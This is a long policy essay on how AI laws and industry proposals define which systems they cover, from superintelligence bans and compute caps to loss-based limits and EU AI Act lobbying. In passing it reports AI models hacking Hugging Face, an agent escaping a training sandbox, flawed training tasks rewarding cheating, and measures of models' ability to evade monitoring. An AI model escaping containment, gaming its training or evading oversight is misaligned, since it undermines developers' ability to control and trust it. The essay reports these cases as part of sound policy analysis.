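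OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was an early argument for this approach. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that an international authority should inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing, but they gave no figure for the threshold. They wanted companies to be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the systems of the time carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same standards to them would "water down" the attention given to the dangerous ones. The exemption covered OpenAI's best product, GPT-4, which was two months old.

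### What would show that a system is superintelligent?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The sentence calling for the prohibition doesn't define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context below it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

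Showing that a system is not superintelligent in this sense would be fairly easy, because it falls short if people still do better at some large class of mental work, such as managing a company. Showing that a system qualifies is much harder, because testers would need a list of cognitive tasks, the best human result on each, a margin that counts as "significantly" and a number of failures that "essentially all" allows. The statement includes none of these. "All humans" also makes the best specialist in every field the standard, whereas OpenAI's contract with Microsoft only required a system to outperform "humans" at most work.

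Testers could gather this evidence only from a finished system, and by then the developer would already have broken a ban on development. To comply, a developer would have to predict the test results before training began.

Some supporters define superintelligence differently. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry calls it "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. Under that definition, nobody could meet the statement's condition for lifting the ban, because a system that scientists agreed was controllable would not be superintelligent.

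A bill with criminal penalties has to settle questions that a public appeal can leave to legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a bill on 3 September 2026. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". Individuals who tried to violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

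This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2025 statement. Suppose testers compare a model with human specialists in ten fields of mental work, and it does better in five, equally well in three and worse in two. It would be superintelligent under the bill's summary, because it matches or exceeds people in eight fields, which is arguably a broad range. It would fall far short of the statement's threshold, because it doesn't outperform the specialists in half the fields.

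The summary's wording might even have covered an existing model, because a system that matches people, as AGI would, meets the summary's test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

The definition may have become narrower before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". This is weak evidence that the text changed, because reporters may have shortened the definition. But the words "match or" could determine whether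 a company was selling an illegal product.

The bill's alternative definition covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that capability directly, so a regulator would have to rely on substitute tests, as developers already do for biological weapons.

Other parts of the bill apply to much less capable systems. Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. OpenAI already rates some of its models High for biology, so this ban could cover models already on sale. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would therefore restrict the leading laboratories immediately, even if the ban on superintelligence covered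 nothing at first. That may be one reason Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, also defines a nearer class of AI system and a more distant one. According to Congress Docket, it defines an "advanced" AI system by the same 10^26-operation threshold as the state laws. It defines superintelligence separately, by features such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

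### A cap low enough to reach models already built

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring, so regulators would not have to recognise superintelligence. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute as the cap allows. The largest models of 2025 used more than 10^26 operations, so headroom (the cap divided by the compute of the largest existing model) was below 0.01.

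The cap would stop companies from training a new model of GPT-4's size, even for harmless uses, although GPT-4 was not superintelligent. It is so low because nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligent system, and a low number leaves a wide margin for error. Inspectors could also enforce it without judging what a model can do.

Like any other compute threshold, a low cap permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for the same performance falls to a third each year, developers could match GPT-4 with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3). MIRI's researchers would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

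The draft would still let people use existing AI applications, since the cap applies to new training. A rule can therefore cover kinds of models that already exist without taking current products off the market, though their makers could not train successors of the same size.

### OpenAI's successive limits

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would allow companies to keep training larger models, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes,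 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan of Anthropic describes it, each laboratory would adopt the same limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A laboratory that reached a limit would not cross it until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Nobody can calculate the headroom without a number, so an outsider can't tell whether the first limit would start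 to restrict models next month or in ten years.

The proposal committed OpenAI to a position it had not taken in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. Altman and Brockman now wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. They argued that laboratories must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that agreement would be hard to reach, and that Altman had explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry was discussing.

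### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of stating pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If the tokens that really come next had received probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_N, then the loss is

L = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N,

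and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers are better. The measurement is made on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well from memory.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls when developers find a more efficient method, even if the training run is no larger. A model like those Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore could not avoid a loss limit just by being efficient. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan calls it an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that lower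 loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

However, loss measures how well a model predicts text, while OpenAI's limits are supposed to be relative to people. To set the limits by loss, someone would have to show which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over humans.

The time until a loss limit binds can be estimated by subtraction. If the best existing model has loss L_0, the limit is L*, and loss falls by r each year, then

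t = (L_0 − L*) / r.

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, models would have taken 2.3 years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss, but at the later rate they would take only about four months. A limit that looks distant based on past progress could therefore start to apply very soon.

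### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. He also gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. His main evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese technology site, presents this comparison in a table.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
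|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while the score rose by 22 points, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The index is Anthropic's own and the table has only seven models, but the gaps are large and the pattern appears at both companies.

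Laboratories could also shift the number, and a cap gives them a reason to, because it rewards a poor test score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Kaplan's argument that changes such as a different training method might make loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. A company whose limit was measured on code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the same skills later by reinforcement learning. The format of the test can also change the result.

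An outside evaluator with a secret test text would make this harder. Testing both companies on the same text would also solve a more basic problem. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves can be compared, not the values. A limit of 0.85 would mean something different for each company until they agreed on a text.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. A badly designed training task can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence, which Kaplan concedes is preliminary and circumstantial, that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company barred from improving one stage of training will put more effort into the other,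 and Lorica notes that it could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

These are good objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements". Those could include the ones Kaplan suggests: overall capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports a first set of internal figures, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

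Neither company has explained how several measures would combine, and whether a model must cross one limit or all of them could matter more than the exact numbers. Suppose the limits were a loss below 0.89 and a capability score above 145. The rule would cover both GPT-4.5 and o3 if crossing either limit were enough to stop a model, but neither if a model had to cross both. In the second case, adding Kaplan's capability index would have made the limit weaker than loss alone.

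He also thinks the measures could work alongside a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under it, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait for some time before using it internally to develop stronger AI. The delay would begin with the next model, so it would not need a threshold above today's best system.

### What a distant limit asks of its signatories

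A limit above today's models lets companies keep improving and selling their products until they reach it. MIRI's cap would preserve current products but stop most improvement, and the pause in the Sanders bill would stop improvement of the most advanced systems until new rules existed. A higher limit better fits the concern of people who think today's models are worth having but a much stronger one could be catastrophic. Many people seem to hold a similar view. In a US poll the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

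A limit that starts above today's models is also easy to endorse, because a company can sign and still train the model it had already planned. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the post as published, which sets no first limit, but it would not be fair to an agreement whose first limit developers would reach in four months at the current pace.

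Past promises offer mixed evidence of what companies do when they reach a limit. In a press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work if their safeguards fell behind, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. Anthropic did weaken its promise in February 2026. But the claim is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused some training that summer after its models hacked Hugging Face. Altman and Brockman wrote that it paused its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI chose to pause both times, and no agreement would have prevented it from carrying on. Casar objected that relying on such voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

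Even a numerical limit could constrain laboratories little if each decided for itself when its monitoring was good enough. A laboratory could reach the limit and announce on the same day that it had passed the milestone, much as OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and, with it, the finding that its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If other laboratories did the same, evaluators with no model of their own to release would at least have the evidence to dispute a laboratory's conclusion.

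## Evidence that a definition was chosen strategically

A company benefits when a definition leaves it out, but that motive alone doesn't show that it arranged the wording. The drafters may have chosen the same words for their own reasons. Comparing what each explanation predicts with the record can help decide between them.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Why the class is empty | What one would expect to find |
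|---|---|
| The companies it would cover wanted it empty | They ask for the excluding words before the drafters adopt them, and they oppose any clause that would bring them back in |
| The drafters were planning for future systems | They say openly that the rule covers nothing yet, forecast when it will, and keep a way to lower the threshold |
| The parties compromised | Successive drafts move between known positions, and the final wording matches nobody's request |
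| Nobody could measure the real concern | The drafters considered a test of capability and dropped it as unworkable, and places with different lobbies chose the same substitute |
| The technology drifted | The class had members at adoption, and it lost them while the text stayed the same |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same rule. A compromise may combine a company's request with a regulator's honest worry about measurement. A legislator may also want credit for a strict-sounding law that restricts nobody. At first, such a law would look much like one that plans for the future, but the legislator would have no reason to want a way to lower the threshold later.

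Some rules are fairly easy to sort. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations fits planning for the future, since an official correctly predicted that the next generation of models would cross it. California's SB 53 fits drift, since it covered existing models when it was adopted but later failed to cover some of the most capable ones. Most of the disputed cases are ones where a company lobbied and the text then changed in its favour.

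### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Evidence supports a charge of strategy only if it would be less likely under the other explanations. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(E | strategy) / P(E | no strategy),

where P(E | strategy) is the probability of finding evidence E if someone chose the definition in order to escape the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's requested wording ends up in the law in 60% of strategic cases and 40% of the others. A match then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that an email admitting the aim turns up in 20% of strategic cases and, because people joke or write carelessly, in 0.5% of the others. Such an email multiplies the odds by 40 and moves the same observer to about 98%. If no email turns up, the observer should drop only to about 45%, because most strategic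 cases wouldn't produce one either.

Internal documents and testimony are the best evidence that a definition was chosen strategically, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or a freedom of information request. Even then, they may not show why the definition was chosen. For instance, Microsoft executives' messages about OpenAI's directors came out in the Musk trial, but the ones GeekWire quoted didn't mention AGI.

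Lobbying papers are good evidence of what a company wanted, but much weaker evidence that the company caused the result, since others may have asked for the same thing or the drafters may have already agreed.

The timing of a revision is hard to interpret because a company reads its policy most closely when a release is near, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. For example, Anthropic weakened a security requirement eight days before it released the first model the requirement applied to, and critics found that suspicious.

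Several revisions in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. If a change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, four in a row would all loosen it about 6% of the time (0.5^4). That calculation assumes that the changes are independent and that nobody selected them because they loosened the rule, and critics' lists often violate both assumptions. In American state laws, the apparent trend depends on which changes one counts. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act began with a duty to hire outside evaluators and lost it after fierce opposition. SB 53 began without that duty, gained it in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. Those deletions suggest steady pressure to loosen the rules, but Illinois then passed the duty as a firm requirement.

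Another sign is the rejection of a clear clause that would have closed the gap with little added burden. This can be strong evidence, because there are few honest reasons to refuse such a clause. SB 1047's equivalence clause doesn't quite meet that standard, since even neutral committee staff thought it was unclear. The EU adopted clauses of this kind. Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers any general-purpose model whose tested capabilities are high enough, and it also lets the European Commission designate smaller models and change the threshold.

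### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. Systems for listed "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, would have to meet strict requirements. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected high-risk systems to make up at most 5% to 15% of all AI applications. General-purpose systems didn't fit this scheme, because the same model could help one customer write poems and another choose whom to hire.

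In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. The official record, which a journalist obtained through a freedom of information request, notes their concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a Commission source as saying that OpenAI did not explain then what good regulation would look like. It did so in September, in a seven-page white paper with four main requests for officials of the Commission and of the Council, which represents the member states.

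| Subject | Draft wording in 2022 | OpenAI's request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exempt if the provider's instructions rule out high-risk uses, unless it has reason to expect misuse | Replace the "unless" with duties to assess and reduce misuse | The adopted Act has separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Realistic generated content | High-risk if text could pass as human, or if audio or video could pass as authentic | Drop the category and rely on labelling rules | Parliament left it out of its June 2023 text |
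| Hiring and education | High-risk uses include "advertising vacancies" and assessing students | Cover only uses with a material effect on someone's opportunities | The adopted Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions |
| Safety updates | A new assessment after each substantial modification | Exempt changes made for safety, and reverse them if they do harm | The adopted Act has no such exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment don't count |

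OpenAI made a good argument that if providers of general-purpose systems lose their exemption once they have reason to expect misuse, they have an incentive not to look for it. But OpenAI also wrote that it believed it already qualified for the exemption, and its proposed wording would have made that position more secure. Under that wording, a company could have kept a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, outside the high-risk rules by writing suitable terms of use and carrying out its own assessments. Public-spirited and self-interested reasons both supported the proposed wording, so we can't tell from the text which mattered more to OpenAI.

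In the white paper, OpenAI also asked for a fast way to add new high-risk uses to the list as AI improved, a request that evasion alone doesn't explain. It welcomed a power to remove uses as well.

OpenAI kept talking to the Commission as the law developed. On 31 March 2023 it met officials, demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told them that instructions could make a model refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. In May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, then withdrew the remark.

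Parliament approved its version on 14 June. That version didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave foundation models a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who had reviewed the white paper. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the bill had changed substantially since then.

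Parliament's version, which Perrigo called the final text, was a negotiating position, and another six months of bargaining followed. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's proposal with the law as adopted in 2024. The law's exemption for listed uses, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, resembles the proposal quite closely. It covers systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which would plausibly include drafting a job advertisement. It also has conditions that OpenAI hadn't suggested. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

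The result for models was less favourable to OpenAI. The law created a new class for models with systemic risk, which included GPT-4 from the beginning. OpenAI kept its general-purpose systems from counting as high-risk by default, but it ended up with duties for its best model that were not in the drafts it complained about in 2022.

Even where the wording matches, OpenAI may not have caused it. The Council's Slovenian presidency had explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from a draft written before the white paper, and Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser duties. In the same month as OpenAI's paper, ten industry associations urged policymakers to leave general-purpose AI out, according to *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022) by the software industry group BSA. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*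 (2022) reports that the US government opposed the duties a month later, arguing that suppliers might not know how customers used their systems and that compliance would sometimes be impossible. Because so many groups asked for similar wording, nobody can tell from the text alone how much OpenAI's request contributed.

Critics also saw a contradiction between OpenAI's private lobbying and its public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, and a few days later OpenAI's leaders proposed strict oversight above a capability level that GPT-4 had not reached. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on systems nobody had built and lighter ones on the systems it was selling. It could have done so to avoid regulation or because it sincerely thought only future systems were dangerous.

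### France, Germany and Mistral

In the autumn of 2023, Parliament and the member states were negotiating over foundation models. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, favoured a tiered approach with stricter rules for the most capable models. In November, France and Germany asked for that approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting early. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the two governments argued homegrown companies such as Mistral would suffer.

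Mistral, a French developer of language models, had been founded in April and had 22 employees. Its co-founder Cédric O had been France's digital minister until the previous year. A French ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying. The group also reports that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department when the company was just over two months old. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate the uses of AI models but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted this position.

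Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly made the same argument on 16 November in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware, and argued that governments ban the malware, not the language.

Two days later, a joint paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), took a similar position. The governments wrote that the risks lay in the application of AI "rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should not impose untested rules on foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model's capabilities and limits. The governments wanted no sanctions at first, but sanctions could follow, after further study, if developers repeatedly broke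 the code.

This sequence is good evidence that the governments wanted to help their own companies. They reportedly said so, and the companies had unusual access to them. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, also thought their motives were domestic, but he left open why they changed course. The governments may have wanted to help their companies and also sincerely believed that governments should regulate uses of AI.

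The claim that the EU set its compute threshold to spare Mistral is much harder to support, because the three governments wrote that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", which is what a threshold creates. If they had only wanted to exempt Mistral, they could have accepted the tiers and argued for a high threshold. The Decoder reports that they worried customers might trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the major, mostly American ones. Their own proposal would have applied to every foundation model, including Mistral's, but with very light duties.

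Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, described its provisions on foundation models as close to a Commission compromise between Spain's tiers and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. The table compares the governments' paper with the deal.

| Subject | The three governments' paper | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties for all models | Model cards under a code of conduct | Binding duties on documentation and copyright |
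| Stricter tier | None | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates |
| Role of codes | The main form of regulation | A way for providers to show that they comply |

Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for large technology companies. That claim has some merit if the baseline is Parliament's June text, because most of the binding duties for ordinary models had been removed. But the companies lost on the main points if the baseline is the governments' paper. Any comparison of requests with results depends on the baseline, and critics and lobbyists will usually choose different ones.

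The companies seemed content with the final Act, but that doesn't show that they wrote it. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive spoke of significant improvements near the end. Mistral's view also changed. Mensch still called the rules workable in March 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported, but four months later the company signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

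*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. A research centre on AI governance had introduced the idea of using compute, and a prominent paper in July 2023 had given 10^26 as an example. No existing model would have met that threshold. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the threshold negotiators chose, 10^25, covered GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. If they had wanted to regulate nobody, they could have used the published figure of 10^26.

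But the negotiators did pick the highest power of ten in that range that still covered any model, and this threshold spared every European developer at the time. Hacker thought this was a mistake because models at around 10^24 operations already posed security risks. He cited a study that put the cost of compliance for such models at about 1% of development costs. If that estimate is right, a threshold of 10^24 would have done little harm to Mistral. The record of positions and results is consistent with both a compromise that protected European companies and a wish to cover only the most capable models. Determining which explanation is right would require the negotiators' notes or testimony about why they chose 10^25.

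In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. People involved in the negotiations had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end. This could mean that Mistral was acting for them, or that they had seen Mistral was already making their case. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France and Germany were still asking for looser rules on the most powerful models in early 2024, so the December deal probably had not given them everything they wanted.

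### Clusters just below a line

Economists have a way to detect avoidance without reading anyone's emails. When a rule begins at a certain size, they count how many cases lie just below the line and compare that with the number they would expect if the line did not exist. This is called bunching analysis. To estimate the expected number, they fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from the line and extend it across the gap. The excess is

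B = Σ (n_j − m_j),

where n_j is the number of cases counted at size j, m_j is the number the curve predicts, and the sum runs over the sizes just below the line. Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at each of 47, 48 and 49 employees, and the actual counts are 110, 130 and 180. The excess is then 10 + 30 + 80 = 120 firms. Firms should also be missing just above the line, since that is where the extra ones would otherwise have been.

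Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found fewer than half as many firms with 50 employees as with 49. From the shape of this drop, they estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. It is hard to explain why so many firms would stop at exactly 49 employees unless they were avoiding these laws.

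Later work by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found that part of the cluster came from firms that under-reported their staff numbers. A cluster can therefore reflect a real change in companies' behavior or only a change in what they reported to the authorities. A bunching test on AI models would have the same problem if it relied on developers' own figures.

Companies can also respond to a boundary between categories. When the United States introduced fuel-economy standards in the 1970s, regulators set lower standards for light trucks than for cars, partly because farmers and tradespeople needed trucks for work. By the late 1990s, a manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. A vehicle could qualify as a light truck if its rear seats came out to leave a flat floor, or if it had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance, regardless of who bought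 it.

Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small family car with removable rear seats, counted as a light truck and raised the average fuel economy of the company's truck fleet. In January 2004 the New York Times reported that Subaru was modifying its Outback, including the sedan, so that regulators would classify it as a truck. The light-truck share of new vehicles grew from about a fifth in the mid-1970s to about half by the early 2000s.

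The market share by itself is weak evidence of avoidance, because petrol was cheap and many people liked large vehicles. Subaru's changes are much better evidence, because they gave the car the features that the definition listed. But Subaru made them long after the government wrote the rule, so they don't show that carmakers had planned in the 1970s to sell family cars as trucks. Similarly, a cluster of AI models just below 10^26 operations would show that developers were responding to the threshold, but not that they had helped to choose it.

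### Could anyone run the test on AI models?

The French study had exact head counts for a whole country's firms. Data on AI models are far worse. CSIS counted about fifteen notable models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026. If their sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one or two would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 by chance. Five or more would fall there only about 1% of the time, so a third of the models would have to be in that band before the cluster became convincing.

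Errors in the estimates would probably hide even a cluster that strong. Nesov's figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models seems to have been at least three times too high. If errors of that size are common, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. The estimates for a real cluster just below the threshold would be spread over almost a factor of ten, and some would be above the threshold.

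Ordinary budgeting could also produce a false cluster, because developers with similar numbers of chips and similar deadlines may end up with training runs of similar size. The French researchers could compare firms with about 50 employees with firms of many other sizes where no law applied. The equivalent check for AI would need training runs near 10^26 operations from before October 2023, when Biden introduced that threshold, but the largest run by then was a fifth of that size.

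Published estimates are therefore too few and too imprecise for the test. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't help much, because it leaves out how far below the line they were. Models at 9 × 10^25 would be worth investigating, while models at 2 × 10^25 would suggest the company was just training efficiently. The European Commission is better placed than outsiders, since every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model, whether or not the model crosses the threshold, but even with perfect figures the Commission would have few models to count.

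### The cases compared

Each claim in the table has its own grade because the evidence in a case can be strong for what a company wanted but weak for what it achieved.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers altered vehicles to qualify as light trucks | Design changes that match the legal definition | Strong |
| OpenAI wanted its general-purpose systems outside the EU's high-risk class | Its white paper and the Commission's record of a meeting | Strong |
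| OpenAI's lobbying produced the EU wording | Close match on hiring and education, but many others lobbied and one request failed | Weak to moderate |
| France and Germany wanted to protect their own AI companies | Their reported arguments and the companies' access to ministers | Fairly strong |
| EU negotiators chose 10^25 to spare Mistral | Mistral was below the line, but the governments said to favour it opposed having tiers | Weak |
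| Opposition narrowed SB 1047's definition | Order of objections and amendments | Moderate |
| SB 1047's opponents wanted an empty class | The class was empty under both definitions | Weak |
| Anthropic loosened its framework to ease a release | Timing | Weak |
| AI developers keep training runs just below a threshold | No usable data | Untested |
| The White House expected models to cross 10^26 soon | An unnamed official's forecast, made before any model crossed | Moderate, and against strategy |
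| Anthropic wants its models outside the law | It proposed a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of them | Moderate, and against the claim |

Anthropic's request for a lower threshold carries some weight as evidence because the company expects the change to be costly. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the threshold would also bind competitors, and a company that already employs safety and legal staff may find new duties easier to meet than a rival without them. A company can also accept a broad definition while arguing for light duties. The French, German and Italian governments took a similar approach in 2023, when they proposed rules that would cover every foundation model but impose no penalties at first.

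## How to write definitions that are harder to escape

Anyone can check which systems a definition covers before the rule is adopted, whereas the motives behind the definition are hard to prove once the rule is in force. The check requires only a list of existing systems and a careful reading of the definition. It would have exposed several of the gaps in American and European rules while they were still drafts.

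### The coverage test

A drafter lists the leading existing systems, marks the ones the rule should cover, and applies the definition to each word by word. The drafter then publishes the results with the draft. If no system qualifies, the drafter also explains why and gives a date by which the first one probably will.

In this example, a drafter in June 2025 wants to cover models clearly more capable than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model in 2024. The drafter defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations and first released on or after 1 July 2025. The table applies this definition and two repaired versions to five real models, all released before July 2025. It uses CSIS's list of models above 10^26 operations and scores on Anthropic's capability index, both of which became public later.

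| Model | On CSIS's list above 10^26 | Index score | Should be covered | Version 1: compute and release date | Version 2: compute only | Version 3: compute, or performs at least as well as GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 127 | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 137 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 140 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| o1 | No | 142.5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
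| o3 | No | 149 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Version 1 covers nothing, because the release date excludes the only model above the compute threshold. Version 2 deletes the date and so covers GPT-4.5, but it misses the other three intended models, all of which have higher scores. A drafter who checked only whether the definition covered any model would have stopped there. Version 3 adds an equivalence clause and covers exactly the four intended models.

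Version 1 covered only released models, but with the date deleted, the later versions can also cover models that only the developer's staff use. The drafter should therefore decide whether to cover unreleased models, and should add some to the list. The list should also include a few imaginary future systems. For example, a model that matches o3 with 5 × 10^24 operations would fall outside version 2 but inside version 3.

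Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so the test should classify a model near the threshold as uncertain. A real law could not use Anthropic's index, because Anthropic would be one of the companies it regulated.

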